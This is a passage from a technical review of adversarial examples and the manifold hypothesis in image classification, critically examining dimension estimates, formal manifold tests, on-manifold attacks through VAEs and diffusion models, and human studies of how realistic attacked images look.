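Separate models for each class were clearly better on three datasets. On SVHN, the random groups did best, but the differences are within the variation between runs, and VAEs showed an advantage for classes. On CIFAR-100, separate models were much worse. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images per class, and say that models which receive the class as an extra input outperformed a single ordinary model on this dataset. In their table, however, those models did worse than the single model, with a score of 206.0. A two-stage generator provides better support, since its score improved from 204.0 to 189.5 with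 one model per class.

Brown and colleagues call disconnected data the simplest explanation for the improvements. This is plausible, but the test can't distinguish separate pieces from pieces joined by a thin strip of rare images, because a network of limited steepness would do poorly on both and splitting the data by class would help with both. The researchers acknowledge that the 1s and 7s of MNIST might be connected.

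Next they estimated the dimension of each class with the maximum-likelihood formula. The estimates differed widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN. For example, they suggest that an 8 should take more numbers to describe than a 1. To check that the differences weren't due to chance, they repeatedly drew random subsets from each class. The estimates varied much less between subsets of the same class than between classes, again except on SVHN. The estimator's weaknesses affect all these figures, though the differences between classes may be more reliable than the absolute values.

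Disconnected pieces and varying dimensions have different consequences for a single generator. A longer code can't make up for disconnected pieces, but varying dimensions don't exclude an exact match. Take

$$G(z_1,z_2)=\big(z_1,\ z_2\max(0,z_1)\big).$$

The outputs form a line for negative z₁ and fill half a plane for positive z₁, so one continuous generator with two code entries covers both a one-dimensional and a two-dimensional part. The code needs enough entries for the part with the most dimensions. On the line, changing z₂ has no effect, so each point has many codes and an attacker can alter the output only by changing z₁. A single limit η on the code therefore permits different kinds of change in different parts of the manifold.

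Variation in dimension seems to matter less in practice than the data's division into separate pieces. On real datasets, Brown and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving each class its own code length, but they did find one on artificial data from BigGAN whose two classes had estimated dimensions of 22 and 3.

### Formal tests of the manifold hypothesis

Estimating the dimension of data assumes that the data have a dimension. Mathematicians have also studied how to test whether data lie close to a low-dimensional set at all. Such a test has to limit how complicated the set may be, because a curve with enough bends can pass close to every photograph in any collection.

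*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2016) gives a procedure for testing whether data lie near a smooth manifold of a chosen dimension, with an upper limit on volume and a lower limit on reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the manifold has only one closest point on it. Sharp bends or sheets that nearly touch make the reach small.

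*Testing the Variety Hypothesis* (Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and colleagues, 2025) replaces manifolds with algebraic varieties, which are sets where one or more polynomials equal zero. For example, the equation xy = 0 describes two lines that cross at a singular point, which a manifold can't have. Varieties can therefore describe data whose parts meet or cross. The degree of the polynomials limits how complex the variety can be.

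After scaling the data to fit in a ball of radius 1, one chooses a dimension k, a degree d and a tolerance t. The test then decides between two statements:

- some variety of dimension k and degree at most 2d has a mean squared distance from the data below 3t/2;
- every variety of dimension k and degree at most d has a mean squared distance above t/2.

At least one of them is always true. To decide with an error probability of at most δ, it is enough to have

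$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{t^2}\log\!\left(\frac{c_1}{t^{c_2}\,\delta}\right)$$

samples, where c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of pixel values, k and d. Lerario and colleagues prove that a suitable algorithm exists but don't construct one.

For photographs, a sensible tolerance t is the size of weak camera noise. After scaling, noise of one brightness step gives a squared distance of about (2/255)², or 0.00006, which makes the factor 1/t² alone about 260 million. If t is instead the squared length of the largest pixel-space attack with ε = 4/255, the factor is about one million, not counting the logarithm.

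*Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (Tamai, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm for a narrower class of varieties, all of them smooth, so singular points are again excluded. When the algorithm finds that the data are close to such a variety, it also returns a candidate. It is guaranteed to work with a number of samples proportional to n^(d+1), where n is the number of pixel values and d is the degree of the polynomials, though fewer might be enough. Even for degree 2, n³ is 29 billion for a CIFAR-10 image and about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

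Neither Lerario and colleagues nor Tamai applies a test to photographs, and the sample requirements make a guaranteed result impractical for now. A positive result would support only the claim that images lie near a low-dimensional set. It wouldn't provide a generator, and because the tests measure average distance, a small share of images could still be far from the set. Testing for exact equality would require a tolerance of zero and therefore infinitely many samples.

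### Why a thin manifold doesn't make a classifier robust

Low dimension helps with ordinary learning. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to separate BigGAN pictures of basenjis and beagles. The classifiers needed more training pictures to reach a given test error when more entries of BigGAN's code were free to vary, but enlarging the pictures had little effect on the number needed. In Squiggles, by contrast, higher resolution made networks trained without noise more accurate but also more vulnerable to pixel-space attacks.

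The two results are compatible because training images determine what a classifier should answer on the manifold and say little about the space around it. Suppose all images lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and the true label is the sign of x₁. For any number c, a classifier that returns the sign of x₁ + cx₂ is perfect on the axis. From the point (1, 0), the distance to its decision boundary is

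$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2}},$$

which is 1 for c = 0 and 0.01 for c = 100. The data give no reason to prefer one classifier to the other. A thinner manifold leaves more directions in which such a choice is open.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines what classifiers do in this surrounding space. The paper defines a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. It samples this set by starting from an image of random noise and changing it by gradient ascent until the probability passes that threshold.

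They measure dimension with TwoNN and with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the participation ratio is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals the number of directions when the variance is spread evenly and is much smaller when a few directions dominate.

| Samples | Participation ratio | TwoNN |
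|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one class | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| Room and scene photographs, one class | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, one text description | over 135,000 of 150,528 | at least 3,450 |

For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the researchers replaced the probability threshold with a similarity threshold. The set of images matching a string of meaningless letters had about the same dimension as the set matching "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets. The researchers conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many inputs that people would not, and that solving adversarial examples requires reducing this dimension.

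The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because the figures of 10 and 20 describe a collection of cat photographs, which is a much smaller set than everything a person would recognise as a cat. In the strict sense, the set of images that a person confidently calls a cat would have all 3,072 dimensions, since a cat with faint noise is still a cat. A typical classifier's set also has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust, because its probabilities change continuously and so every input in the set is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that also belong.

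The participation ratio also depends on where the search starts. Random noise has almost equal variance in every direction, so its ratio is close to the maximum. On an ordinary network, the search stops after a very small change, and the samples are still almost pure noise. On a robust network, it moves much further, so the samples contain more of the class's structure. In the study, the squared distance travelled was about 600 for the networks with the lowest dimensions and close to zero for those with the highest. The correlation between dimension and robustness is therefore partly a result of the method, and doesn't establish that high dimension causes adversarial examples.

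For ordinary networks, the samples look like static, although the network is more than 90% confident about each one. For the most robust network shown, some are recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, and the participation ratios for those classes are 140, 133 and 80.

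## Attacks and defences that use approximate generators

When an on-manifold attack uses a trained generator as a stand-in for the image manifold, its success has three possible causes:

- the classifier mislabels a realistic image whose true label hasn't changed;
- the generator produces something that isn't a realistic image, and the classifier fails on it;
- the attack changes the true label, and the classifier's new answer is right.

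Only a failure of the first kind is an on-manifold adversarial example, but an attack's success rate includes all three kinds. People can help separate them by judging what an attacked image shows and whether it could be an ordinary photograph. Testing the classifier on projected images before any attack also helps, because a poor copy can cause a misclassification on its own.

### Attacks through a VAE

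*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (preprint 2022, journal version 2025) examines how much of classifiers' weakness comes from on-manifold examples. For the smaller datasets, the researchers used a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives the class label along with the code. The attack changes the code and keeps the label fixed. The codes had 10 numbers for MNIST digits and 128 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives accuracies in percent.

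| Data and training | No attack | Pixel-space attack | Attack on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| MNIST, standard adversarial | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| MNIST, on-manifold adversarial | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| MNIST, both | 98.45 | 95.70 | 96.03 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-10, on-manifold adversarial | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
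| CIFAR-10, both | 79.21 | 49.77 | 28.54 |
| CIFAR-100, normal | 67.26 | 7.31 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial | 50.85 | 27.27 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100, on-manifold adversarial | 45.21 | 1.21 | 10.75 |
| CIFAR-100, both | 48.34 | 25.55 | 10.12 |

Training against one attack gave little protection against the other on all three datasets, and training against both gave nearly as much protection as the better single method. All twelve of the paper's ImageNet accuracies also appear in Lin and colleagues' table, so they don't add a fourth case.

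On-manifold attacks succeeded more often than pixel-space attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on MNIST the pixel-space attack did more damage to the normally trained network. The researchers' conclusion that on-manifold attacks succeed more often therefore does not hold for that network. The comparison also depends on the limits on how much each attack can change, which on CIFAR-10 were 8/255 for each pixel value and 0.1 for the code.

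More seriously, the paper doesn't give the classifiers' accuracy on decoded images before the attack. The researchers acknowledge that the VAE was not good enough for CIFAR-10 and that even small changes to the code blurred the output, which is why they chose such a low limit. Blur may therefore account for some of the fall from 91.80% to 3.41%.

On-manifold adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on Stutz and colleagues' letters and on OM-ImageNet, but here it lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on CIFAR-100. This drop also suggests that the attacked images were poor substitutes for photographs.

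On MNIST, the generator seems to have made the task too easy. After on-manifold training, the network reached 99.66% accuracy under a one-step attack on the code, compared with 98.63% on unattacked real digits. Since the decoder receives the true label, it may turn an ambiguous 5 into a clear one.

### Directions of large variance

The same paper tests an approximation of the manifold that needs no generator. For each class, the researchers compute the directions in pixel space along which the training images vary most, which are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Their eigenspace attack can change a photograph only along a chosen number of these directions. The attack starts from the photograph itself, so there is no reconstruction error, and the size of the change is limited by an ordinary distance in pixel space.

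But these directions don't define the same set as a generator does. If the data lie on a circle, they vary equally in both dimensions of the plane, so an attack along the two leading directions can leave the circle and reach any point in the plane. The method treats the manifold as flat and gives every image in a class the same permitted directions.

On CIFAR-10, the attack along the 500 leading directions reduced a normally trained network's accuracy from 92.14% to 12%. An attack along the 500 directions with the least variance, which the researchers use to represent off-manifold changes, reduced it to 22%, and an attack using all 3,072 directions reduced it to 5.27%. The leading directions were more damaging, but the network was also very vulnerable to changes in directions in which photographs vary little.

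The results for the adversarially trained network are hard to interpret. With attacks restricted to 1,000 directions, the accuracies were 58.74% and 66.43%, but the text gives the lower figure for the directions of least variance, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. Both are also below the 73.22% reported for an unrestricted attack. If both kinds of attack find the worst change within the same size limit, the restricted one can't be more damaging, so the size limits probably differed.

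The researchers also found that their attacks through the VAE moved images mainly along the leading directions, which they take as a sign that the two methods agree. But VAEs tend to produce smooth images, and broad, smooth differences account for most of the variance between photographs. The methods may agree because neither can change much fine detail, whether or not the manifold contains it.

### Proofs for a linear generator

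The paper's theorems concern two classes of Gaussian data with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. For the class with mean μ, the generator is G(z) = μ + Wz, where z has q entries. If the data vary in only q directions, the range of G equals the support of the data, so the exact manifold assumption holds.

The loss in this model measures how improbable an image is under the Gaussian for its class. Apart from a constant, it equals half the squared length of the code. The most damaging change of length ε therefore lengthens the code in the direction it already points, which raises the loss by

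$$\tfrac12\big(\|z\|+\varepsilon\big)^2-\tfrac12\|z\|^2=\varepsilon\|z\|+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2.$$

A typical code has length √q, so for q = 512 and ε = 1 the loss rises by about 23.1. The paper writes this increase in terms of a penalty L on the size of the attack and states that it is proportional to q/L². But its exact formula, (q/2)[(L/(L − 1))² − 1], is close to q/L when L is large, so the stated rate appears to be wrong.

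A pixel-space attack makes the loss infinite because the model assigns zero density to any point off the manifold. The researchers conclude that standard adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects errors on the manifold.

How far this applies to neural classifiers is doubtful. A classifier can still label an improbable image correctly. Lengthening the code moves an image away from the centre of its class, and for half of the images it also moves them away from the boundary with the other class. Also, nothing about training only on labels would make a classifier give infinite loss to a photograph with faint noise.

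The model also predicts what adversarial training does to the fitted distribution. If the data have variance λ in some direction, standard adversarial training multiplies it by

$$\tfrac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda}+\sqrt{\tfrac14+\frac{1}{L\lambda}}.$$

This is an increase of 2% when Lλ = 100 and of 162% when Lλ = 1, so the directions with the least variance grow most. On-manifold training stretches all q directions by the same factor. The researchers found matching patterns in adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where pixel-space attacks on adversarially trained networks raised the smallest variances and attacks on the code raised the largest. But adding equal random noise in every direction would also raise the smallest variances most in relative terms, so the pixel-space result is a weak test of the prediction.

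### Earlier attacks and defences

As early as 2018, Song, Shu and colleagues used a GAN to generate adversarial images from scratch and asked people to check their labels. These images have no reconstruction error because there is no original photograph to reconstruct, but they also have no original label. The generator is given an intended class but may not produce it, so a person has to confirm the label.

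Other researchers used generators for defence. In 2017, Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues introduced Invert-and-Classify, which replaces an input with the generator's closest output before classifying it. Defense-GAN took the same approach in 2018. Both defences rely on the assumption that the classifier makes no mistakes on the manifold. If so, every adversarial example lies off the manifold, and moving it back should restore the right answer.

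Later evaluations found these defences weaker than their developers had claimed, and Jang and colleagues describe them as still vulnerable despite the promising theory behind them. Projection can't remove an adversarial image that the generator can produce. Jang and colleagues met this problem with their flow, but it applies to other generators too.

### Attacks through diffusion models

Newer attacks rely on diffusion models or their autoencoders. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which changes the codes of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, treats the decoder as an approximate model of natural images. It prepares an attack on one classifier and tests it on others. The paper claims that its changes follow the image manifold, citing measurements that show they are broad and smooth. But a broad, smooth change can still take an image off the manifold, as adding a large smudge to a photograph usually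 would.

Unlike the VAE study, this one tests the classifiers on reconstructions without an attack. Encoding and decoding alone fooled them on 10.2% of images, compared with 89.9% for the full attack, so poor reconstruction can't explain most of the failures. The reconstructions were still far from perfect, with a PSNR of 25.98 before the attack, which corresponds to a typical error of about 13 brightness steps per value.

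After the attack, the PSNR was 22.26, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 20 steps. The attack's nominal limit was 16 steps for any single value, which would guarantee a PSNR of at least 24.05. But the method penalizes larger changes without forbidding them, and the average image evidently exceeded the limit.

People could usually tell that this attack's images had been modified. Eight participants judged whether images from several attacks, 50 per attack, were original or modified. They judged real photographs to be original 91.5% of the time, and images from this attack 19.0% of the time. The paper describes the study as small and treats it as a rough indication. Participants weren't asked what the images showed, so the results don't show how many true labels had changed.

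The attack also worked against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. When prepared using a ResNet-50 classifier, the attack succeeded against DiffPure 63.9% of the time, compared with 15.9% to 35.5% for seven competing attacks. The paper's explanation is that smooth changes are harder to separate from the image. This fits the weakness of projection defences, since a generator is poor at removing changes it can produce itself. The changes were also large, which may have helped.

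Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, start from noise instead of a photograph and steer the diffusion process until a classifier outputs a particular wrong class. They split each steering step into a part that changes the estimated probability density and a part that moves along a surface of equal density, and they keep only the second part. They treat this surface as the manifold. In a space of n dimensions it normally has n − 1 dimensions, so staying on it excludes only one direction at each step, whereas the manifold in the exact manifold assumption has far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

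Because the images are new, there is no reconstruction error to measure, and the evidence of realism consists of automatic scores for 1,300 images per setting. At the strongest steering, the FID score (lower is better) was 69.37 for AdvDiff, an earlier method that uses the whole steering step, and 44.89 for the new method. The restriction therefore seems to prevent severe damage, but at each method's best setting the scores were almost equal, at 34.66 and 33.90.

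The scores at weaker settings show that FID reveals little about individual pictures. When Lee and colleagues increased the steering strength from 0.5 to 2, FID improved from 35.74 to 33.90, but the Inception Score worsened from 34.29 to 31.48. The Inception Score rewards images that a network classifies confidently and that cover many classes.

A change of true label is a particular concern here because the target was always the next class in ImageNet's list, which often puts similar animals side by side. For example, the tiger shark follows the great white shark. If the attack turns a picture of a great white shark into a convincing tiger shark, the classifier is right to label it a tiger shark. The attack reached its target in up to 100% of cases, but without human labels nobody can tell how many of those pictures showed the target class.

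### What people noticed

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of how attacked images look to people. It tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, all aimed at an adversarially trained ResNet-50. After passing tests of colour vision and comprehension, 346 participants each rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). This gave 17,300 ratings for each kind of image.

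| Attack | Type | Participants | Success against the classifier | Rating, real | Rating, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 74 | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 61 | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 |

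An ordinary significance test can't show that attacked images look real, because a small study may fail to find a difference that exists. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the two average ratings differ by less than 0.2. All six attacks failed, and the smallest gap was 1.11, for AdvPP.

ACA is the most relevant to the manifold question because it maps a photograph onto what its designers treat as a low-dimensional manifold inside a diffusion model, then moves along it. Fazlija and colleagues report that it produced entirely new images that only vaguely resembled the originals. Moving through a generator's codes can therefore lead far from the starting photograph without producing convincing pictures.

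The results for DiffAttack differ from those in *Latent Transfer Attack*, where eight participants mistook the attack's images for originals 57% of the time. The choice of classifier may explain part of the difference, because fooling an adversarially trained network takes larger changes, which are easier to see.

In Fazlija and colleagues' table, the two least successful attacks received the highest ratings for realism and the most successful one received the lowest, although the paper says that an attack's success against the classifier doesn't correlate with how real its images look. Six attacks are too few to establish a trend, but this is what one would expect if part of an attack's success comes from unrealistic images.

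The study also compared people's ratings with automatic measures of image quality, several of which resemble FID. Combined, these measures ranked Natural Color Fool best, although people found it the least convincing. This is a reason to be cautious about using FID as evidence of realism, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the study computed the measures only on successful attacks, about 2,700 images for Natural Color Fool and about 240 for AdvPP. FID-like distances come out too high when there are few images, so AdvPP's poor score partly reflects its small sample.

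Even this study can't separate the three causes completely. Participants judged whether an image looked modified, not what it showed. They also didn't rate photographs that had passed through a diffusion model without an attack, so poor reconstruction may explain some of the low ratings for the diffusion attacks.

### Controls for an on-manifold claim

Suppose a classifier labels 900 photographs correctly. It labels only 750 of them correctly after they are projected onto the generator's range, and only 150 after an on-manifold attack. Of the 750 errors, the generator alone caused 150 and the attack caused the other 600. If people then find that 100 of those 600 attacked images show a different class and another 200 couldn't be real photographs, 300 on-manifold errors remain, or 40% of the original 750.

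This calculation requires the classifier's accuracy on projected images without an attack. Researchers should start attacks only from projections that the classifier labels correctly and that people still recognise as the original class. Otherwise, they would attribute existing errors to the attack.

They also need human labels for the attacked images. People disagree about some ordinary photographs too, so the same participants should label originals, projections and attacked images in mixed order, with an option for images that show no clear class. Participants also need to judge realism separately, because a badly distorted dog can still be recognisable as a dog. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since Fazlija and colleagues report that one of their studies cost about £215.

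The remaining control changes the codes at random by the same amount as the attack does. If random changes fool the classifier as often as the attack, the search has found no special weakness, and the generator may produce poor images around those codes. In the linear Gaussian model, a random change of length 1 raises the loss by an average of 0.5, compared with 23.1 for the worst change, so a real attack should be easy to distinguish from random changes.

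An attack may also succeed just by choosing directions in which the generator's output changes quickly. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with random changes that alter the picture as much as the attack does. If people find the attacked pictures less realistic than the randomly changed ones, the attack is probably exploiting faults in the generator as well as in the classifier.
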